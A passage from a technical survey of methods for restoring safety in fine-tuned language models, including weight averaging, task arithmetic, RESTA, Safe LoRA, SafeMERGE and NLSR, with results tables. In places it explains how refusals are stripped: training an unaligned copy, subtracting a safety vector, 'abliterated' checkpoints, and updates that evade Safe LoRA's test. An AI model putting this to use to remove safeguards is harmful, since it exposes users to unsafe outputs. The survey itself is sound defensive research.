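No value of $\lambda$ gives good results on all four measures. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the model keeps 98% of its gain in instruction following but only 35% of its gain on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, and averaging undoes only 20% of the damage to calibration. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro is highest at about $\lambda = 0.4$, where instruction following has fallen by almost half.

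Averaged weights don't always perform as well as choosing between the two models with a weighted coin, though they did for CLIP. Choosing the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B 90% of the time would preserve 90% of its gain in instruction following, but the averaged weights at $\lambda = 0.9$ preserved only 48%. In the same model, performance can therefore change gradually with $\lambda$ on exam questions and sharply on another ability. Going beyond the fine-tuned weights does even more damage. When Hu and colleagues scaled Gemma's update to $\lambda = 2$, instruction following fell to 10% and accuracy on hard mathematics to 0.6%.

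They defend averaging with a pretrained model by arguing that the result is never less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their own figures don't quite support this, since all nine averages of Qwen2.5-7B scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. An owner about to release a chatbot will care more about the drop from the instruction-tuned model's score of 82.8.

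Plain averaging can only move the model along the line between its original and fine-tuned weights. Giving each block of layers its own ratio, as Lin and colleagues did, relaxes this constraint a little, and repairing only selected layers relaxes it further. Another option is to treat the fine-tuning update as a task vector and add or subtract a second task vector that points in a different direction.

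### Choosing the mixing weight

Trying a new value of $\lambda$ requires no training, so researchers usually build nine models, with values from 0.1 to 0.9, and test each. Most of the effort goes into the testing and getting the right data for it. Without such data, Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5. Picking the best value on the test sets themselves would have added 0.3 points on ImageNet, 0.5 on the average of the five shifted sets and at most 1.1 on any one of them. Dang and colleagues also settled on 0.5, and Hu and colleagues found it a reasonable default for calibration and exam accuracy. The table above shows that 0.5 would be a poor choice for someone who cared about toxicity.

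Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by the task score on held-out examples and used no safety data. This is convenient, because anyone who fine-tunes a model has task examples, but it is also risky. On the medical Llama, plain averaging with $\lambda$ chosen this way cut the HEx-PHI rate from 38.9% to 4.1%, while SLERP, with $\lambda$ chosen by the same rule, cut it only to 24.3%. Since the two methods usually produce very similar models at the same $\lambda$, the most likely explanation is that the task scores selected different values. Few owners would notice the difference between those scores, 57.4 and 57.9, yet one merged model gave harmful answers about six times as often as the other.

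People who control the training run can instead add a term to the training loss that keeps the model's outputs close to the original's. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) tried this on a video-search model and reached the same balance in one run as averaging did afterwards, without having to choose $\lambda$. Lin and colleagues had found that averaging worked better than penalties of this sort for RLHF, so neither approach is always better. A practical advantage of averaging is that the model's owner can choose the balance after seeing the damage. To choose it well for safety drift, the owner needs a few hundred harmful prompts alongside the task examples, and some harmless prompts to check for over-refusal.

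## Can a behaviour be added or subtracted as a difference between weights?

Averaging with the original model makes the weight update smaller but can't change its direction. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that the difference between two checkpoints is also useful on its own, even for editing a third model that had no part in producing it. They named this difference a task vector:

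$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights of the model being edited, and $\alpha$ is a number the user picks. Addition means applying one or more vectors with positive $\alpha$, negation means applying a vector with negative $\alpha$, and scaling means changing the size of $\alpha$.

Vectors can also form analogies. Ilharco and colleagues built a sentiment classifier for Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp data. They took a vector from labelled Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. For the smallest model, accuracy was 89.9%, against 88.6% for training on Amazon alone and 91.1% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. Later researchers have used similar arithmetic to carry instruction-following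 from one model to another. All the models need the same architecture, and in these experiments they also shared pretrained weights.

### Subtraction removes whatever overlaps

To repair a fine-tuned model by negation, its owner trains a separate copy of the original model only on examples of the unwanted behaviour, computes the copy's task vector and subtracts it from the fine-tuned model's weights. This is difficult because any dataset also teaches the copy things other than the unwanted behaviour.

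Suppose that training on medical dialogue changes three weights by $\Delta = (0.04, 0.03, 0.02)$. Suppose also that the first change adds medical knowledge, the second makes answers more direct, and the third makes the model comply with harmful requests. (Real weights don't have such tidy roles.) A copy trained on harmful questions with detailed answers might learn directness as well as compliance, giving $\tau_{\text{harm}} = (0, 0.03, 0.02)$. Then

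$$\Delta - \tau_{\text{harm}} = (0.04,\ 0,\ 0).$$

Subtracting the whole vector removes the harmful change and leaves the medical knowledge intact, but it also removes the model's directness. Subtracting half the vector leaves $(0.04, 0.015, 0.01)$, because $\alpha$ scales both parts together, as the mixing weight does in averaging. Someone who knew that $(0, 0.03, 0)$ was the useful part of the overlap could subtract only the remainder, $(0, 0, 0.02)$, and keep both the medical knowledge and the directness.

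The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) vectors. In this example, it is 0.67.

### Negating a toxic vector

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. They trained it on online comments rated above 0.8 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the resulting vector from the pretrained model. A classifier judged 1,000 text samples from each version. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better.

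| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0.0% | above 10 billion |

The random vector had no effect, so the improvement came from the direction of the edit, not just from disturbing the weights. Training against toxic comments (gradient ascent) removed toxic text only by destroying the model's ability to write. The small rise in perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the largest $\alpha$ that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the pretrained model's. Negation worked less well on smaller models. Toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% for GPT-2 Medium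 and from 3.7% to 2.5% for GPT-2 Small.

This is easier than repairing a badly damaged model, since GPT-2 rarely wrote toxic text in the first place. In image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues found that subtracting a vector lowered accuracy most on tasks where training had raised it most. They conclude that negation is harder when a model already shows the behaviour strongly, because further training on it barely changes the model and gives a less clear direction to reverse. For such cases they suggest gradient ascent and adding only part of the resulting vector. Song and Zheng report that aggressive negation often harms fluency and task performance, and that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place.

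In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) give evidence that overlap causes some of this damage. When they subtracted a whole toxic vector from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, its toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one benchmark but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen. The model's average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning dropped from 35.9 to 31.5.

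They then tried to subtract only the part of the vector that was specific to toxicity. Each matrix in a task vector can change the layer's output only in certain directions, which make up its column space. If the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column spaces of two such matrices, then $P_1 = U_1U_1^\top$ and $P_2 = U_2U_2^\top$ project onto those spaces. Applying both projections leaves a shared direction unchanged (eigenvalue 1) and shrinks the others. Damirchi and colleagues treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared and remove them:

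$$\tau_{\text{unique}} = \tau - P_{\text{shared}}\,\tau.$$

To find the shared directions, the researchers compared the toxic vector with vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, trained on subjects such as physics or on general instructions. Subtracting only the part unique to the toxic vector lowered the ToxiGen score to 32.1, while the average on knowledge and reasoning stayed between 34.2 and 34.7. Removing the overlap seems to have allowed a stronger subtraction before other skills declined. But the result depends on the comparison models, and performance on the other tests was worst when the researchers used only two vectors to find the overlap.

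### RESTA: adding safety back

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, applied task arithmetic to safety drift. Their method, RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic), adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. An obvious way to make one would be to subtract the model before alignment from the model after it. But alignment usually teaches helpfulness and caution together, so the difference would contain both. They instead removed the safety training from a copy of the original model, Llama-2-7B-Chat:

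1. They fine-tuned the original on ordinary English instructions, which weakened its refusals, and collected its answers to CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories.
2. They picked 100 questions that it had answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4, and trained a fresh copy of the original on those questions and answers. This produced an unaligned copy.
3. They subtracted the unaligned copy's weights from the original's to get the safety vector.
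4. They added half of this vector to each fine-tuned model.

In symbols, with $\gamma = 0.5$,

$$\tau_{\text{safe}} = W_{\text{orig}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{ft}} + \gamma\,\tau_{\text{safe}}.$$

Since $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ is the vector for harmful training with its sign reversed, adding it is the same as negating a harmful vector. The method assumes that fine-tuning adds a useful change and takes away some amount $\beta$ of the safety vector, so that

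$$W_{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{orig}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - \beta\,\tau_{\text{safe}}, \qquad W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{orig}} + \tau_{\text{task}} - (\beta - \gamma)\,\tau_{\text{safe}}.$$

The repair would be perfect if $\gamma$ equalled $\beta$. A smaller $\gamma$ leaves some of the damage, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it was originally, which could lead it to refuse more harmless requests. Nobody knows $\beta$ in advance, and real safety drift may not follow a single direction.

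An optional step, DARE (drop and rescale), thins out the weight update before the safety vector goes in. It sets each entry of $\Delta$ to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving entries by $1-p$. The expected value of an entry $\delta$ is unchanged:

$$p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta.$$

With the drop rate Bhardwaj and colleagues used, $p = 0.3$, ten entries of 0.07 would typically become three zeros and seven entries of 0.10, with the same total. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), which introduced DARE, reports that even after 90% of the entries were dropped, the model's internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the originals. Leaving out the rescaling usually gave worse results.

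DARE alone does little to restore safety. On CatQA, it lowered average harmfulness from 33.6% to 31.5% after LoRA fine-tuning and hardly at all after full fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that DARE leaves more entries free for the safety vector to act on, but they don't test this explanation.

### What RESTA recovers and what it costs

The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets (Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics), with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They made one safety vector for each tuning method and used it for all five datasets. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful, averaged over the five datasets.

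| Benchmark | Original | LoRA: before repair | RESTA | RESTA + DARE | Full tuning: before repair | RESTA | RESTA + DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| AdversarialQA | 1.5% | 29.7% | 10.3% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| DangerousQA | 1.5% | 7.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

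The paper's headline result is that harmfulness, averaged over the last three benchmarks, fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% with full fine-tuning. The 5.1% is with DARE, while the 1.5% uses the better result on each benchmark, with or without DARE. The paper's full fine-tuning averages for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA also don't match its scores for the individual datasets. Recalculated from those scores, as in the table, the fall without DARE is from 10.9% to 2.0%, which is still large.

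Recovery was weakest on CatQA after LoRA, where RESTA without DARE reversed about 65% of the increase in harmfulness. This is surprising because the safety vector came from CatQA questions. The coding model did worst, still answering about a fifth of the questions harmfully. The fixed $\gamma$ may be part of the reason. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied $\gamma$ for the model trained on Chinese instructions, safety kept improving up to $\gamma = 1$, where it reached the original model's level with little loss of task performance.

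RESTA without DARE lowered task scores by an average of 2.41% after LoRA and 0.47% after full fine-tuning. These are percentages of the fine-tuned scores, and the original model could already do much of each task, so the drops are larger as a share of the improvement from fine-tuning.

| Task | Original | LoRA: before repair | RESTA | Gain preserved | Full tuning: before repair | RESTA | Gain preserved |
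|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 78% | 65.8 | 65.8 | 100% |
| Hindi | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 86% | 43.2 | 43.0 | 97% |
| English | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 67% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100% |
| Code | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 71% | 18.3 | 17.7 | 91% |
| Mathematics | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 100% | 31.4 | 31.8 | 105% |

On average, RESTA kept about 80% of the gain after LoRA and nearly all of it after full fine-tuning. The individual percentages are rough, since the drop in code performance after LoRA is two problems out of 164.

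The safety vector also helped in other languages, though less completely. On a Chinese translation of CatQA, it lowered average harmfulness after LoRA fine-tuning from 55.1% to 37.8%, still above the original model's 15.3%. All these experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model and did not measure over-refusal. *Safety Arithmetic*, another method, combines this kind of weight edit with a correction to the activations.

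Song and Zheng point out that subtracting a safety vector from an aligned model can also produce an unaligned one. In RESTA, subtracting the full vector from the original model exactly recovers the unaligned copy from step 2.

### When vectors interfere

A repaired model contains at least two changes, one for the task and one for safety. Ilharco and colleagues had encouraging results combining vectors for image classification. Adding two vectors gave a model that had, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. The vectors were mostly close to orthogonal, which the researchers suspected was why they interfered so little with each other.

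But orthogonal vectors can still interfere. Take two updates to the same matrix:

$$\tau_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tau_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.05 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The updates $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ change different weights, so their cosine similarity is zero. But for the input $(1, 1)$, both change the first output, $\tau_A$ by 0.01 and $\tau_B$ by 0.05. Most of the combined change comes from $\tau_B$, and averaging the two updates halves both changes but keeps the five-to-one ratio.

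Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found a severe imbalance between two safety skills. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, to rate medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two, giving each equal weight, in four ways: plain averaging, SLERP, TIES, and DARE followed by TIES. TIES discards small entries, picks a sign for each weight and averages only the entries that agree with that sign.

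| Model | Harm ratings correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merged models refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, nearly as many as the refusal specialist, but rated at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. Guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so the merged models probably often gave no rating.

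The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, but the refusal vector was four to five times longer in every layer. Methods that select entries by size favour the larger vector, and TIES kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of sign conflicts.

Part of the difference in size between the vectors may come from the training data, since the refusal model saw about 262,000 examples and the rating model about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, but rating accuracy still didn't exceed 10.5% with plain averaging, SLERP or TIES. With DARE and TIES together it rose to 20.0%, but that model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Vector size therefore matters but may not explain the whole collapse. The retrained refusal model was weaker on its own, which complicates the comparison. Rescaling the original vectors to equal length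 would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers did not do this.

Adding a safety vector to a specialized model can overwrite its finer judgement with a broad habit of refusal. A content moderator or a medical triage assistant has to distinguish degrees of harm, and it could lose that ability and still have a very low attack success rate. The merged Gemma models also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between safety and over-refusal. Comparing the lengths of the vectors before adding them is an easy precaution, but only tests of both safety and the specialized skill can show whether the combination works.

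### Merging models found in the wild

Public repositories hold many fine-tuned versions of popular models, so an owner might hope to repair one by merging it with others. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested whether such merges improve general ability. They took four original models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random subsets using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks.

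Only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. Merging two fine-tuned versions beat the original only 49% of the time, but every merge of six or more beat it. Merging all 12 scored an average of 1.02 points above the original, even though the individual versions had averaged 1.11 points below it. TIES gained 0.13 points with 12 versions, and two methods that reshape the vectors' subspaces lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

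The success of task arithmetic owes a lot to how gently this version changed the model. The software divided the sum of the vectors by their number, and the vectors were nearly orthogonal. If $n$ orthogonal vectors each have length $r$, their average has length

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i \right\rVert = \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 12 vectors, this is about $0.29r$, so the merged model stays much closer to the original than a typical fine-tuned version. When Hitit and colleagues added the vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the scale. They suspect that TIES does worse because it removes the small and conflicting entries that would otherwise cancel out. But averaging keeps only a twelfth of each specialist's update, so the merged model may lose much of the skill that each specialist's owner wanted to keep.

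Merging did less damage when the models had clear roles. Combining three mathematics and three medical versions of Qwen3 worked almost as well on each subject as merging only that subject's specialists. This seems to conflict with the collapse that Choudhary and colleagues found. A possible reason for the difference is that mathematics and medicine involve different questions, while the two safety models in their study had learned incompatible responses to the same kind of prompt.

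Merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can also make the result less safe, as Hammoud and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper cited by Choudhary and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. The risk is realistic for public checkpoints, since each of the four pools that Hitit and colleagues used contained at least one "abliterated" model, whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals. None of their 16 benchmarks measures refusal, so a merged model's average score could rise by a point even if the model became much less safe.

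## Can the repair be confined to the layers or parameters that did the damage?

Averaging and task arithmetic edit the whole model, including the useful changes from fine-tuning. If the harm comes from only some layers, or from some of the numbers in each matrix, a repair could change those and leave the rest of the update alone. Seth and colleagues order weight repairs by how much of the model they edit, from the whole model down to layers, neurons and circuits (small groups of connected components). They note that more targeted edits depend more on correctly locating the parts of the model responsible for safety. Each targeted method therefore needs a rule for finding the damage as well as an edit to repair it.

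### Safe LoRA: testing one layer at a time

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the changes that alignment made as a guide to which later changes are safe. For each weight matrix, they subtract the pretrained weights from the original model's weights:

$$V = W_{\text{orig}} - W_{\text{pre}}.$$

Many developers of open models publish both checkpoints, so the method needs no data or training. $V$, a safety vector for one matrix, combines helpfulness with caution. Replacing the pretrained model with a copy of the original model trained on harmful examples gave almost the same results.

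Safe LoRA does not add $V$ to the model. It projects the weight update onto the directions in $V$'s column space, using the matrix

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top.$$

Multiplying the weight update $\Delta$ by $\hat{C}$ keeps the part that acts in those directions and drops the rest. The method then compares the update with its projected version by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta,\ \hat{C}\Delta\rangle_F}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F\,\lVert\hat{C}\Delta\rVert_F}.$$

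The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the projected update replaces the full one; otherwise the matrix keeps its full update. Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that a large departure from the alignment directions is the root cause of safety drift.

Computing the inverse is slow, so they mostly use $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert_F$, which takes about 1/250 of the time. It also did slightly better in their tests. Here is the calculation for the update from the first section and an invented $V$:

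$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.01 & -0.02 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, alignment changed only the second output, so $C$ keeps the second row of the update and drops the first. The similarity is

$$s = \frac{0.0005}{0.0707 \times 0.0224} \approx 0.32.$$

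With $\tau = 0.35$, the matrix fails the test and gets the projected update. For the input $(1, 2)$, the repaired matrix gives $(0.40, 1.07)$. The first output returns to its original value, and the second keeps its fine-tuned value. If alignment had changed only the first output, $s$ would have been 0.95 and the matrix would have kept the whole update.

The test doesn't distinguish an update that strengthens alignment from one that reverses it. An update of $-V$ would turn the original model back into the pretrained one, but it lies entirely in the column space of $V$, so it gets a perfect score of 1 under the exact projection. Hsu and colleagues also warn that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

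The exact projection also does nothing when $V$ is square and invertible, because $\hat{C}$ is then the identity matrix. It did restore safety in the experiments, so either the matrices lacked full rank or rounding errors in the inverse affected the result.

The faster version is a true projection only if $V$ has the right size. If every entry of $V$ above were a tenth as large, $C\Delta$ would also be a tenth as large, but $s$ would still be 0.32. So for layers that fail the test, the faster version can shrink the update as well as filter it.

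### Safe LoRA on malicious and mixed data

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with rank-8 LoRA on two matrices in each layer, 64 in total. (They and later researchers count each of these matrices as a "layer".) They first trained on 100 harmful examples alone, then on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the same 100 examples. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Each cell gives the results for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order.

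| Model and training data | Quality or task score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, harmful only | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 | 3.0 / 95.8 / 3.0% |
| Llama-3, harmful only | 5.18 / 5.85 / 5.05 | 7.3 / 94.9 / 6.4% |
| Llama-2, summaries and harmful | 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 | 3.0 / 45.5 / 8.8% |
| Llama-3, summaries and harmful | 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 | 6.4 / 20.6 / 10.3% |

The score in the first two rows is a rating of general chat quality out of 10. In the other two, it measures overlap with reference summaries, as a percentage.

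On purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues projected every matrix, and the repaired models scored almost the same as the originals on everything. Deleting the update altogether would have produced the same scores, so these results give little evidence about whether the method can separate good changes from bad.

Mixed data is a better test because the model also learns something worth keeping. On this data, Safe LoRA reversed 86% of the increase in attack success for Llama-2 and preserved 95% of the gain in summarization. For Llama-3, it reversed 72% and preserved 98%. Llama-2 needed changes to only seven of the 64 matrices, while Llama-3 needed changes to about 35%. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-3's weaker alignment, which makes $V$ a less useful guide.

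On the mixed data, the much simpler precaution of adding ten safety examples before training did about as well, with attack success rates of 10.3% for Llama-2 and 8.5% for Llama-3. But it failed on Alpaca's 50,000 ordinary instructions, where the rate for Llama-2 was 86.7% with no defence, 80% with the added examples and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. Ten examples were presumably too few to matter among so many.

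When fine-tuning has done little damage to a model's safety, repairing it can reduce task performance more than it improves safety. After training on harmless summaries alone, Llama-3's attack success rate was 7.3%, less than a point above the original model's. Safe LoRA lowered the rate to 7.0% but also lowered the summarization score by 1.4 points. Harmless summaries had done more damage to Llama-2, and there the repair cut the rate from 9.7% to 3.9% while the task score rose slightly.

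The method also worked after full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, with the same projection applied to the whole weight difference. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes AsFT, which applies the idea during training by keeping each step in line with the safety directions.

### SafeMERGE: the same test with a different edit

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, keep Safe LoRA's test but replace its edit. They train a second copy of the original model on harmful prompts paired with safe replies, using between 100 and 2,500 examples, and keep the safest version. Where a layer of the fine-tuned model fails the test, they average its update with the safe copy's update for the same layer:

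$$\Delta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{ft}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

Layers that pass keep their full fine-tuning. In the best settings, $\alpha$ was 0.7 or 0.8, so the safe copy made up only 20% to 30% of the mixture in the layers that failed. The safe copy does not depend on the task, so an owner can train it once and reuse it for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

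The researchers fine-tuned four models with LoRA on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). They used a safety classifier to judge the models' answers to DirectHarm, a set of openly harmful requests. The table lists the original model, the fine-tuned model, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE, in that order.

| Model and task | Task accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
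| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 22.7 / 27.4 / 26.2 / 27.0 | 5.0 / 27.8 / 10.2 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 72.6 / 71.4 / 72.2 | 5.0 / 12.5 / 10.7 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 73.8 / 78.2 / 77.9 / 78.5 | 11.3 / 28.3 / 15.1 / 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 74.4 / 78.8 / 78.3 / 79.0 | 11.3 / 23.5 / 16.7 / 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 58.4 / 70.1 / 74.4 / 72.9 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 22.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 73.6 / 79.6 / 82.8 / 80.3 | 18.2 / 26.0 / 19.5 / 8.5 |
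| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 77.0 / 78.1 / 78.4 | 14.2 / 22.1 / 19.4 / 10.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 73.2 / 78.8 / 79.1 / 79.5 | 14.2 / 20.2 / 17.1 / 11.1 |

SafeMERGE produced fewer harmful answers than Safe LoRA in every comparison. It preserved at least 91% of the gain from fine-tuning, and in six comparisons the repaired model did better on the task than the fine-tuned one.

In those six rows, the repaired model was also safer than the original, so SafeMERGE must be adding new safety training as well as undoing damage. This makes the comparison with Safe LoRA uneven, since Safe LoRA had no safety data. The added training may also make the model refuse more harmless requests, which a count of harmful answers can't reveal. Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks.

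A fairer comparison is with a method that has access to safety data, such as mixing 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Models repaired with SafeMERGE gave fewer harmful answers than models trained this way in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other.

### How many layers, and which ones?

Raising the threshold $\tau$ makes more layers fail, which improves safety but lowers task accuracy. At $\tau = 1$, the result approaches an ordinary merge of the whole update. Merging as few as eight layers substantially reduced harmful answers. The best balance came at thresholds of 0.65 to 0.75, where SafeMERGE changed 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the two Qwen models. The repair was selective, but it edited 44% to 61% of the fine-tuned matrices rather than just a few.

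The threshold and the mixing weight also affect each other, so an owner has to tune them together. Djuhera and colleagues examined both settings using GSM8K and DirectHarm, two of the tests in the table, so results on new tasks may be somewhat worse with the recommended values.

Choosing the right layers seems to matter. The researchers also tried picking layers by Euclidean distance, which reflects both the size and direction of a change. Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.1%, well below the original model's 73.8%, and it still gave harmful answers 17.4% of the time. When they used cosine similarity, accuracy was 78.5% and the rate of harmful answers was 8.8%. The size of a change is a poor guide to its harm because fine-tuning can change a layer a lot for the task without making it less safe.

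Djuhera and colleagues describe failing layers as those whose updates are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction. The formula detects only the orthogonal updates, because $C$ has no negative eigenvalues and so $s$ cannot be negative, whichever way the update points.

Djuhera and colleagues also compared SafeMERGE with methods that edit the whole model. RESTA kept only 8% to 48% of the gain from fine-tuning, and an equal-weight merge with the original model kept 50% to 93%. These figures probably overstate the advantage of working layer by layer, because Djuhera and colleagues had to rebuild RESTA with different harmful data. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' own tests, RESTA kept about 80% of the gain after LoRA fine-tuning.

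### NLSR: choosing positions within a layer

A layer that fails a safety test may still hold much of what the model learned about its task. *NLSR* (neuron-level safety realignment; Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore restores only selected entries of the two LoRA matrices in selected layers. The paper calls these individual entries "neurons".

The method begins with a reference model that is safer than the original. Yi and colleagues align a model in two stages, first on harmless answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, and extend the change from the second stage beyond where training stopped:

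$$W_{\text{ref}} = W_{\text{second}} + \beta\,(W_{\text{second}} - W_{\text{first}}), \qquad \beta = 0.9.$$

An entry that rose from 0.10 to 0.14 in the second stage becomes 0.176 in the reference model. This adds a task vector to the model it was computed from.

To find the weight entries that matter for safety, they run prompts with safe answers through the reference model and record each layer's outputs. They use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the variation in those outputs, project the weights onto these directions, and select the 20% of entries with the largest values. For each layer, they then measure the cosine similarity between the selected entries in the fine-tuned and reference models. They choose which layers to repair at random, giving less similar layers a higher chance, capped at 50%. In the chosen layers, they replace the selected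 fine-tuned entries with the reference values and leave the rest unchanged.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples per task, 5% of them harmful. The table gives the fine-tuned model, Safe LoRA and NLSR.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.8 / 94.0 / 95.2 | 56.6 / 52.1 / 20.4 |
| News topics | 88.8 / 75.7 / 87.8 | 55.7 / 48.5 / 19.7 |
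| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 51.0 / 27.2 / 55.6 | 53.2 / 45.0 / 15.4 |

NLSR reduced harmful answers far more than Safe LoRA did, with almost no loss in task performance. But the starting model was unusually weak, since Yi and colleagues aligned the pretrained Llama-3-8B themselves with about 2,000 examples per stage. The results may therefore not hold for a commercial chat model.

Restoring randomly selected positions as a control lowered harmful answers on the sentiment task from 56.6% to 46.1%, while restoring the positions NLSR selected lowered them to 20.4%. About 29% of NLSR's improvement was therefore possible without knowing which positions mattered for safety. Wanda and SNIP, two standard ways of ranking weights by importance, lowered harmful answers to 31.4% and 30.1%. Their selections overlapped heavily with NLSR's but left about 50% more harmful answers than NLSR's did.

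Much of the effect also comes from the safer reference model. When the researchers skipped the extrapolation and took replacement values from the ordinary aligned model, harmful answers rose by 14.5 points on news topics and 16.4 on arithmetic.

### Antidote: deleting weights

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, need neither the original model nor a safer one. They score every weight in the fine-tuned model by how much it contributes when the model processes harmful questions and answers:

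$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

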